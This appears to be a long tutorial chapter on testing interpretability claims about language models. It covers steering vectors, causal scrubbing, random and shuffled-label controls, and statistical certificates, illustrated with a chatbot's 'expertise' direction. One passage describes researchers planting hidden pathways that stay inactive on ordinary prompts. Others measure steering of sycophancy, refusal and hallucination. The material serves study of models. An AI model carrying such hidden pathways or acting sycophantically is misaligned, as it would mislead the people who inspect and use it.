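The direction works almost as well on new messages as on the old ones. On tax, however, it closes only half the gap, so it seems partly specific to the topics that the team used to find it. In the last group of messages, the chatbot still explains much more to the beginners than to the experts without a swap, so it can recognise expertise behind plain wording. But the direction accounts for only a fifth of that difference. It probably represents technical vocabulary more than expertise, and the chatbot must also track expertise somewhere else.

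The team needs the results from runs without the swap to draw this conclusion. If the chatbot had treated jargon-using beginners and plain-spoken experts alike, the swap would have had no difference to transfer, and its failure would not have been evidence against the direction.

### How to hold out cases when replies are open-ended

For modular addition, a held-out case is a new pair of numbers. Open-ended replies vary in more ways, so a team can hold out cases by prompt, topic, kind of user, intervention strength and scoring method. The team should fix the direction, the layer and the prediction before looking at the held-out results.

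New prompts are the easiest cases to hold out, but an average over them can hide those on which an intervention has the opposite of its intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its personality and attitudes. Steering worked on average, but it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the held-out prompts (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour). Researchers should therefore report how often an intervention has the opposite effect as well as the average change.

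Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions and the two groups of activations were well separated. In a thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun suggests that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that a model represents non-linearly. However, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports that measures of separation did not predict success across 50 behaviours. Since the evidence conflicts, good separation can't replace a test on held-out prompts.

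A held-out topic should include questions the model already handles well. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that the second statement follows from the first. This was right for "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". When they applied steering only to the contradictions, the model got them all right. When they applied the same vector to questions the model had been getting right, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector pushed the model to answer "contradiction" and did not repair its reasoning. They call this check Cross-Rule Transfer and recommend it for any claim that steering has repaired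 a skill.

Whether an intervention works can depend on the kind of user as much as on the topic. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact right and one from a user who had it wrong. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, which is the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. This suggests that the direction made the models oppose the user regardless of the facts.

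Luo and colleagues also show why a team should vary the scoring method. Only the Qwen model did well with both kinds of user on the fixed-choice scores, and only on one of them. When the models wrote freely and three people rated the replies, the DeepSeek model passed and Qwen failed. With users who were wrong, steering raised the share of replies stating the correct fact by 17.2 percentage points in DeepSeek and 1.6 in Qwen. An automatic judge could not replace the raters because it scored 0.562 against their labels, below the researchers' minimum of 0.80. For the expertise claim, a team might find the direction by counting explained terms, then ask new readers which of two replies was written for a beginner.

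Finally, a team can predict the effects of strengths that they haven't tried. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the neurons that four models rely on to judge statements true or false. On their scale, a strength of 1 leaves a neuron's value unchanged, −1 replaces it with the value from an opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They fitted straight lines to the effects at 1, 0 and −1, then used the lines to predict the effects at ½ and −½. The typical error was within 9% of the range of each effect. The effects levelled off beyond −1, so the lines hold only within the natural range. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* describes a related limit, where a trait grows stronger as researchers steer harder, then weakens if they steer harder still. If the expertise direction represents degrees of expertise, a half-strength swap should give replies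 with an intermediate number of explanations.

### Causal scrubbing

The swap between users changes the part that is supposed to matter, while causal scrubbing swaps everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in 2022 as a general test for mechanistic explanations.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another part, C, and the third number are irrelevant. The test goes as follows:

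1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "yes".
2. Start at the output and work backwards. If the hypothesis is right, D can come from any input with the same answer, so pick one at random, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. Take A from a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 2, 1), and B from a random input whose second number is not, such as (1, 3, 9).
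4. Take everything irrelevant from random inputs. This includes C, and also the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.
5. Let the network finish, and score its output against the right answer for the original input. Repeat this many times and average the scores.

The scrubbed network mixes activations from several unrelated inputs, but it should still answer correctly if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research measures how much of the network's performance survives:

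performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss)

They test the hypothesis that C's activations contain no relevant information by replacing them with C's activations from a random other input. The replacements keep the usual size and spread and lose only the connection to the current input. Setting the activations to zero would test a different claim, because the network might need them to have their usual size and spread even if they contain no relevant information.

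Redwood Research studied a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They first tested a hypothesis about which attention heads carry the answer and how some of those heads compute their part. Two versions recovered 88% and 84% of the performance. Testing all the claims together lowered the figure to 72%, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and so can fail in more ways. They also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model that has seen "Harry Potter" earlier in a text predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. In a two-layer model, that account recovered only 35% of the performance, but it recovered 86% after the team expanded it to include more routes for the information.

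Causal scrubbing doesn't need a correct answer, since it can use any average measure of the output, such as the share of technical terms explained. For the expertise claim, the team would replace the direction's value with the value from any other user with the same expertise, whatever their topic, mood or spelling. The direction passes if the replies still explain as much. However, the claim covers only a small part of what the chatbot does, and scrubbing everything else would destroy its grammar and its knowledge of drugs. The team therefore has to leave most of the network unchanged, which makes the test much weaker than it was for the bracket checker.

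The method can also pass a wrong explanation. If every expert in the data uses jargon, swapping between users of equal expertise also swaps between users of similar vocabulary, so an explanation based on expertise and one based on vocabulary get the same score. An incomplete explanation can also score too well. Some models have parts that suppress a useful rule, and if the hypothesis leaves those parts out, scrubbing disables them and makes the rule look more effective than it is.

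One member of the team later said the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the group to stop working on interpretability. This researcher thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model, and that people should instead judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under a similar test. A low score is still useful to someone studying helpfulness, because it shows that information reaches the reply by routes the explanation omits.

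### When steering works for another reason

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether successful steering puts a model into the state it would normally reach by itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. They also made a version of each prompt with the translations shuffled, so that "dog" might come with the Spanish for "cat" and the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same kind of prompts, using verbs in the present and past tense.

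The researchers built a steering vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on 45 correct prompts. They added it while the model read a shuffled prompt, to see whether it would restore the right answer. They tested each model on 64 new prompts and measured how far its preference moved towards the right answer. As a reference, they copied the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer and scored the resulting improvement as 1.

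| Change made during the shuffled prompt | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Target steering vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Same vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Correct prompt's activation, copied at one layer | −0.015 | 0.014 |
| This prompt's natural change, enlarged | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Steering vector for a different task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
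| Random direction | −0.316 | 0.175 |

The natural change is the difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The team rescaled the last four vectors to match the target vector's length.

In Llama, the target vector scored 0.824 and no comparison direction scored above 0.085, so the direction clearly mattered. In Qwen, three comparison directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665, above the target vector's 0.544, but the margins of error overlap, so the order of these four is uncertain. Two of the three came from the same task as the target vector, so their success isn't surprising. The third, a vector for a different task, is stronger evidence against a specific mechanism because it worked about as well as the target vector.

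Even Llama's result doesn't show that steering recreated the natural state. Copying the real activation at the same layer had almost no effect, and a steering vector the size of the natural change had almost none either. The vectors that worked were 26 times as large as the natural change in Llama and 77 times as large in Qwen.

Shih and colleagues then used two arbitrary labels for the right and wrong answers, and reversed the labels while keeping the task the same. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. A vector that represented "the correct answer" should have pushed towards whichever label was correct, but the steering effect did not follow the reversal, and in Qwen it favoured the same label on average both times.

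These results cover one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. They changed only the last token of the prompt, so the natural state could be stored elsewhere or spread over several layers. But the vectors had passed an ordinary test on held-out prompts, which alone would have suggested that they captured the task.

The same researchers found an edit that a model did use as a stored value. They trained a version of Qwen to track a position through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They changed one internal value for the current position but left the written text alone. The model applied the next move to the changed value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match,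 which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

The expertise claim allows a similar test. Suppose the patient asks about apixaban and then about capital gains tax, and the team copies in the nurse's value while the model answers each question. If the value represents knowledge of medicine, the medical reply should explain fewer terms and the tax reply as many as before. If the direction only suppresses explanations, both replies should explain fewer terms.

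### Activations outside their natural range

A patch can create an activation that no input would produce, even when it combines two activations that inputs do produce. Suppose all of a model's natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. In the same way, copying a chatbot's representation of a cardiologist's expertise into its processing of a frightened beginner's message may combine values that the chatbot has never processed together.

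Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, produce activations outside the model's natural range. These are harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but misleading if they trigger a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and that happens to give the predicted output. As a partial remedy, the researchers added a penalty to the search to discourage activations outside the natural range. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate.

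In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out which successes are misleading. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could activate when an intervention produced an unusual state. The researchers could switch the pathways off to check whether each of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", a patched activation's distance from its natural neighbours did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes, with an AUC-ROC between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning each intervention while holding every neuron in later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the model's decision disappeared. This method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway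 pushed single neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some cases, but none was reliable.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a simpler warning that flags a patched activation if it lies far from the usual ones, and classifies it as harmful if the patch also has a large effect. Liu and Chen found that distances of this type gave inconsistent results across models and tasks. The size of the effect doesn't identify harmful patches either, because a patch that works through the real mechanism should also have a large effect.

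It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary research. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on this, but only when the researchers prevented the search from using the direction that carried the information. When researchers planted pathways that affected single neurons, distributed alignment search used them for 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task. A method that searches for whatever produces the right output will use an unnatural route if it finds one, so a team that learns its expertise direction this way has more to check than one that takes a difference of averages.

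### Parts that compensate after an ablation

In the exclusive-or network, ablating either pair of neurons had no effect because the other pair gave the same answers. Something similar happens in the language model GPT-2 small, which uses three attention heads to write the recipient's name in the name-completion task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

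Ablating one head at a time underestimates the effect of the main heads, because the backups compensate for them, and may miss the backups, which do little while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, to find heads whose effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUC-ROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

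Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. In their account, many of these parts oppose the main signal all the time, and an ablation removes what they were opposing. A part's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

contribution = *b* + *gλ*

where *λ* is the strength of the main signal and *b* and *g* are constants. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *g* is −2 (invented numbers). At full strength the part contributes −1.5, so it works against the answer. With the signal removed it contributes 0.5. It seems to have come to the rescue, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of the 81 parts that the researchers tested on true-or-false statements, 52 opposed the main signal in this way, 16 reinforced it, and the other 13 had no clear relationship with it.

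Their straight line fits only seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both processes in another small model. As researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so. Under either account, a team that ablates the expertise direction and sees no change should repeat the search in the ablated model before concluding that the direction doesn't matter.

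### Side effects

An intervention can produce the predicted change and also alter many other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models and used a judge model to score each reply on 67 behaviours, such as refusing, showing initiative and explaining in depth. Steering one behaviour changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, so steering a single behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

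The effect of steering one behaviour on another often differs from the reverse effect. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The angle between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Ong and colleagues instead estimate how a change would spread through the later layers, using only unsteered runs. For the larger side effects, their estimates correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

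Side effects also vary between models. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, reducing hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in different models, while reasoning scores hardly changed. A fixed list of checks may miss the damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering settings that passed a chosen set of capability tests still harmed abilities outside that set.

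The most worrying side effect for the expertise claim is terser replies, because terseness could also explain the team's original result. A single pattern, running roughly from elaborate replies to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects that Ong and colleagues measured. A direction that makes replies terse would also make them explain fewer terms, so it would pass the team's original test. Comparing replies of equal length wouldn't rule this out, because length accounted for at most 19% of the links. The team could also count advanced details, such as how apixaban interacts with other drugs. Copying the nurse's value into the patient's run should reduce the explanations under either account, but it should reduce the advanced details only if the direction represents terseness. If it represents expertise, the advanced details should stay the same or increase.

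## Would a false explanation pass the same tests?

On new messages, copying in the expert's value along the expertise direction closed 76% of the gap between replies to beginners and replies to experts. If adding an arbitrary vector of the same size closes 70% of the gap, then almost any disturbance makes the chatbot explain less, and the direction may have little to do with expertise. If arbitrary vectors close only 5%, the 76% is much better evidence. Researchers therefore need controls, which are deliberately meaningless or rival explanations that they put through the same test.

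### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional scenes. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests of pure noise give about 50 false alarms.

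Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has similar problems. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing and so had no mechanism for recognising sentiment. Yet some components of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

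A standard correction for multiple comparisons deals with the correlations. The probe is a harder case because it found real information. A random network still produces different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful", and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which activations go with praise. A fair test therefore compares a probe on the trained network with the same probe on random networks, not with guessing.

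Méloux and colleagues made this comparison on three tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from them.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The team kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token, and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations after all the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so the model builds up some representation of location, but far less than a comparison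 with guessing suggests.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

To test an explanation against *B* controls, the researcher scores all of them and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real explanation) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 controls matches the real score, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three do, it is 4/21, or 0.19. The researcher has to apply the whole method to each control. If the real explanation came from a search for the best layer, each control needs its own search too.

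Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate made from limited data. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it can take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error, how much the explanation changes with different data or settings, and which alternatives they tested it against. For example, the information may already have been in the embeddings, or a partly trained model might give the same result. Many of these tests need little compute, even for large models. The proposal isn't meant for exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses.

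Some researchers prefer to judge explanations by their practical usefulness. Méloux and colleagues share that aim, but point out that a meaningless explanation can also do well on a practical benchmark, so such benchmarks need controls too. They describe their own test as a low bar. It can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the network, such as the two circuits that compute XOR.

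### What each control rules out

| Control | What it shares with the real test | What the real result rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | The size of the change | Any change this large has the effect |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The examples and the method | The method gives effective directions whatever the labels are |
| Random direction matched for disruption | The effect on unrelated text | The real direction only disturbs the model more |
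| Untrained network | The inputs and the architecture | The information was in the words and needed no learning |
| Rival concept | The usual correlation with the target | The direction represents the rival |

Random directions are the easiest control to run and usually the easiest to beat. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size, so a random direction is almost unrelated to the concept under test.

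Real directions sometimes fail even this test. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports several cases, in models used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where the chosen steering vector changed the classification score about as much as 20 random vectors did. Researchers need a sample of random directions to see how much their effects vary. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a model towards stories with more changes in relationships but used only one fixed random direction for comparison, so it is hard to know whether that direction's effect was typical.

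To shuffle the labels for the expertise direction, the team would keep the same pairs of messages and toss a coin for each pair to decide which message is labelled as the expert's. They would then compute the direction as before. If directions computed from the shuffled labels also reduce explanations, the effect must come from the prompts or the method, because the labels are random.

Two directions of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. Researchers therefore use the KL divergence to measure how much each direction changes the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. If steering shifts the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 71% and 29%, the KL divergence is about 0.1. The researchers then adjust the strength of each random direction until it disrupts the model as much as the real direction does.

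Untrained networks are useful for checking whether a model has learned to represent expertise, but they aren't much use for testing steering, because their output is gibberish. Whether trained networks score differently from random ones also depends on the measure. The scores that Heap and colleagues studied often failed to separate the two, but in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark of tools that split activations into features, simple classifiers reached 94% accuracy on a trained model's activations and 84% on a random model's. On another measure, the random model scored higher. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related control, which keeps the trained language model but freezes part of the feature-finding tool at random values.

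Rival concepts need the most thought because somebody has to come up with them. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, give an example that most people would miss. They asked models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with the answers labelled A, B and C in that order. They then built a direction that pushed the models towards "expected", but it might have represented the letter C rather than the concept.

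To find out, they kept the same direction but reassigned the letters, so that A might mean "expected", as Shih and colleagues did with their two labels. With the original labels, steering raised the score for the target answer by 4.63 more than random directions did. Under the five other ways of assigning the letters, the effect on the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. The direction therefore mostly followed the letter, even though it had outperformed the random control.

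This was not true for every model and task. In a larger test that also varied the order of the answers and the symbols used to label them, the Qwen model followed an answer's meaning more than its letter, while the other three models did the opposite. On a different set of moral judgments, the models as a group followed the meaning. A team therefore has to check for this rival explanation on its own model and task.

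### Controls on 109 steering settings

*How Far Can You Steer?* uses the first three controls on a large scale. It steered four chat models towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. It chose the layer and strength using one set of two-choice questions, then measured the effect on new ones. Across the resulting 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The study then compared each setting with 20 control directions of each kind.

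| Control | Average gain of the control directions | Settings where the real direction clearly won |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Equal disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

A clear win means a gain above the 97.5th percentile of the controls, which with 20 directions is close to beating all of them.

The averages can hide strong effects from the controls, making all three look equally harmless. If half the control directions raise sycophancy by ten points and half lower it by ten, their average gain is zero. A shuffled direction is as likely to point away from the real direction as towards it, so the average gain for shuffled directions should be near zero however strong their individual effects are. The last column is more informative, and it shows that the real direction failed to win clearly against shuffled labels in 30 settings.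 In Llama 3.1, it won in only 17 of 32.

The controls also used the layer that the study had chosen for the real direction. A random direction might have done better with its own layer search, which the test that Méloux and colleagues propose would allow.

These controls apply only to two-choice questions. When the models wrote freely, steering changed their sycophancy as expected. A judge model rated it 1.35 out of 4 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the models were steered towards it or against it. Passing a control on multiple-choice answers is therefore weak evidence about helpful replies, which are almost always free text.

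### Directions for what a user wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied one part of being helpful, which is judging whether someone who shares a finished project wants recognition or criticism. A list of improvements will disappoint a person who wanted recognition. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects, such as a birdhouse. The two messages in a pair ended with the same words, and only the opening revealed what the sender wanted.

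In six models, a probe on the activations at the end of the message identified what the sender wanted almost perfectly, even with phrasings it hadn't been trained on. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance. Yet Qwen2.5-3B offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition. Steering raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%.

Kwon then steered the model on 24 messages, once towards criticism and once towards recognition, and counted the replies that offered feedback. There were 17 when steering towards criticism and 3 when steering towards recognition, a difference of 14. None of 48 random directions of the same length produced a difference that large, which gives a *p* of 1/49, or 0.02. Most had much smaller effects, but the strongest reached 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the real direction produced a difference of 16 and the strongest random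 one 15. Directions fitted to shuffled labels reached at most 10 in the first model and 9 in Qwen2.5-7B.

These results depend on reply length. When Kwon allowed 100 tokens instead of 45, the difference in Qwen2.5-3B fell to 4, while one random direction reached 12. The model began by congratulating the sender, then went back to giving feedback. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the real direction beat the random ones only in the longer replies, by 7 to 3.

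Kwon also tested several rival concepts:

- The probe might have detected that the message contained a request, since people who want criticism usually ask for it. But the probe still worked when both kinds of sender made an explicit request.
- It might have detected warmth. A probe trained only on warm messages still identified what the sender wanted in neutral ones, though with an accuracy of only 63% in Llama and 83% in Qwen.
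- Steering might have changed only the opening words, such as "Congratulations". In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the first sentence of each reply left the effect just as large.
- Steering might simply have suppressed feedback. Kwon fitted another direction to whether replies contained feedback, ignoring what the sender wanted, and its cosine with the original direction was only 0.09 to 0.13.

The last rival explanation, that steering made the model reluctant to criticise anyone, is the hardest to dismiss. When Kwon steered towards recognition on messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. Such reluctance would produce this drop, but so would treating these senders as wanting recognition. The low cosine doesn't rule it out either, because two directions that are far apart can have similar effects.

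The random control also revealed a failure when Kwon repeated the study with people who wanted either emotional support or practical help. Probes identified which they wanted with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% from the words alone. But in the two models Kwon steered, the real direction scored 6 and 11, while the strongest random directions scored 19 and 16. The models represented what these people wanted, but Kwon could not attribute the steering effect to that representation.

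### How similar is a control to the real direction?

In *SteerCheck*, Luo and colleagues asked which controls researchers need before crediting an effect to a direction's label. They took a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 others, all adjusted to cause the same disruption on unrelated prompts. A third of the others were random, a third were random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations varied most, and a third came from shuffled labels.

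The random directions produced 26.5% of the real direction's effect on average, so about a quarter of the improvement required no information about sycophancy. The real direction beat every direction in the first two groups, but four of the 320 shuffled directions beat it, which gives a *p* of 5/321, or 0.0156. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so they recorded a failure.

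They then found that all four of those directions had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the real one, so shuffling the labels had not removed the concept. For example, suppose four pairs of messages all differ in the same way. Flipping one pair's label halves the average difference, but rescaling it to full length gives the original direction again. If a coin toss decides whether to flip each pair's label, five of the 16 possible outcomes give the original direction, five give its reverse, and in the other six the differences cancel out.

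Real pairs differ in other ways too, which weakens the resemblance. Luo and colleagues estimate the typical size of the cosine between a shuffled direction and the real one as

*A* = typical length of a pair's difference along the real direction / typical full length of that difference

If a typical difference has length 5, and 3 of that lies along the real direction, *A* is 0.6. For the sycophancy direction, *A* was 0.606 and the measured value was 0.577. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5. Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because it shrinks the whole shuffled average and rescaling reverses the shrinkage. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines alongside the test result. The cosines probably also help explain why shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat in the 109 settings.

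The same data show how precisely the effect identifies a direction:

| Cosine with the real direction | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 is about 73° away from the real one but has almost three-quarters of its effect. The effect does depend on direction, since the opposite direction reverses it. But many directions would reduce sycophancy nearly as well, so a large effect is poor evidence that the team has found the one that represents sycophancy. These figures cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the table mixes the three kinds of control.

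A failed test is also hard to interpret unless a real effect can pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran the full set of tests on a direction for continuing English text in French. The direction passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek. In these runs, they flipped exactly half the labels in every block of 16, so the differences between pairs would cancel completely if all the pairs differed in the same way.

### A specific effect may not be the normal mechanism

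Passing every control shows that a direction has an effect the controls lack, but the model may still never use that direction when nobody is steering. In Llama, for example, the translation vector that Shih and colleagues tested clearly outperformed its comparison vectors, but only when it was many times larger than any natural change.

Their model that tracks a position through a series of moves allows a more direct comparison, because they had already found 16 dimensions that held part of the current position. An ordinary steering vector they built for the same task succeeded on 64.3% of new examples, compared with 80% for changing the stored position directly. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in those 16 dimensions, so it was mostly changing something else, which the outputs alone would not have shown. The researchers could not rule out that later layers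 converted this into a change to the stored position.

They also checked whether the edit supplies a position or an answer. They pasted in the stored value from another run in which a different move came next, so the two accounts predicted different answers. The model applied the current move to the pasted position in 80% of cases and repeated the other run's answer in 20%. For the expertise direction, the team could copy the value from a nurse's question that called for a long list of side effects into a patient's question about when to take a pill. If the value represents expertise, the reply should use more technical language about timing and leave out the side effects.

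## How many trials does a claim about mechanism need?

Controls show what score a meaningless direction would get. A team also needs to know how many prompts to run, and the usual way of choosing a direction inflates its score.

Suppose a team tries 20 directions, each on its own 100 prompts, and counts how often steering produces the predicted change. Suppose all 20 really work 88% of the time. Their scores will differ by a few points through luck, and the best will typically be about 94%. If the team reports that score, anyone who repeats the test of that direction on new prompts should expect 88%.

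*MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many treatments, explains that effects chosen for being large tend to overestimate the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the bias is worst when samples are small, results are noisy and the candidates are nearly tied. Held-out prompts don't help if the team also uses them to choose the winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language model leaderboards, finds that the bias remains on held-out tasks because sorting by score selects for good luck as well as ability.

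### How often a good score misleads

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured this problem with interchange interventions on attention heads in the name-completion task. An intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the name that was right in the other sentence. They tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 influential heads in each of six small language models, on 2,048 pairs of sentences, so they knew exactly which combinations succeeded on more than 90% of those pairs.

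Next they imitated ordinary practice, which is to score the candidate sets on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set scores above the threshold. This accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. In a separate test on another small model, they used an automatic search to find promising sets. Of 855 claims that were false for every set the search proposed, the search's own scores supported 151.

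The parts that a search selects can also change with the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of the same prompts, in which some prompts appeared twice and others not at all. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, and the average was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14 at that level. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They tested only tasks with short, definite answers, not open-ended replies.

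### A running score

A researcher can guard against lucky results by keeping a running score. To test the claim that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time, the researcher starts the score at 1, then multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 (about 1.056) after each success and by 0.05/0.10 (0.5) after each failure. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a true success rate of 95% divided by its probability at 90%. The researcher accepts the claim if the score ever reaches 20.

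If the true rate is only 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks it and whenever they stop. An ordinary significance test lacks this protection, because someone who repeats it after every 100 prompts and stops at the first significant result has many chances of a false alarm.

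He and colleagues call a stopping rule with this protection a certificate. Its error level, α, is the highest probability of accepting a false claim. Here α is 0.05, so the score has to reach 1/α, or 20.

If the true rate is 95%, 100 trials contain about 95 successes and 5 failures. Together they multiply the score by (0.95/0.90)⁹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 5.3, so the researcher needs more trials to reach 20. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give the number directly. Each trial adds on average

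0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0514 − 0.0347 = 0.0167

The logarithm of the score has to rise from 0 to ln 20, which is about 3.00. That takes 3.00/0.0167, or about 180 trials.

### The distance to the nearest falsifying mechanism

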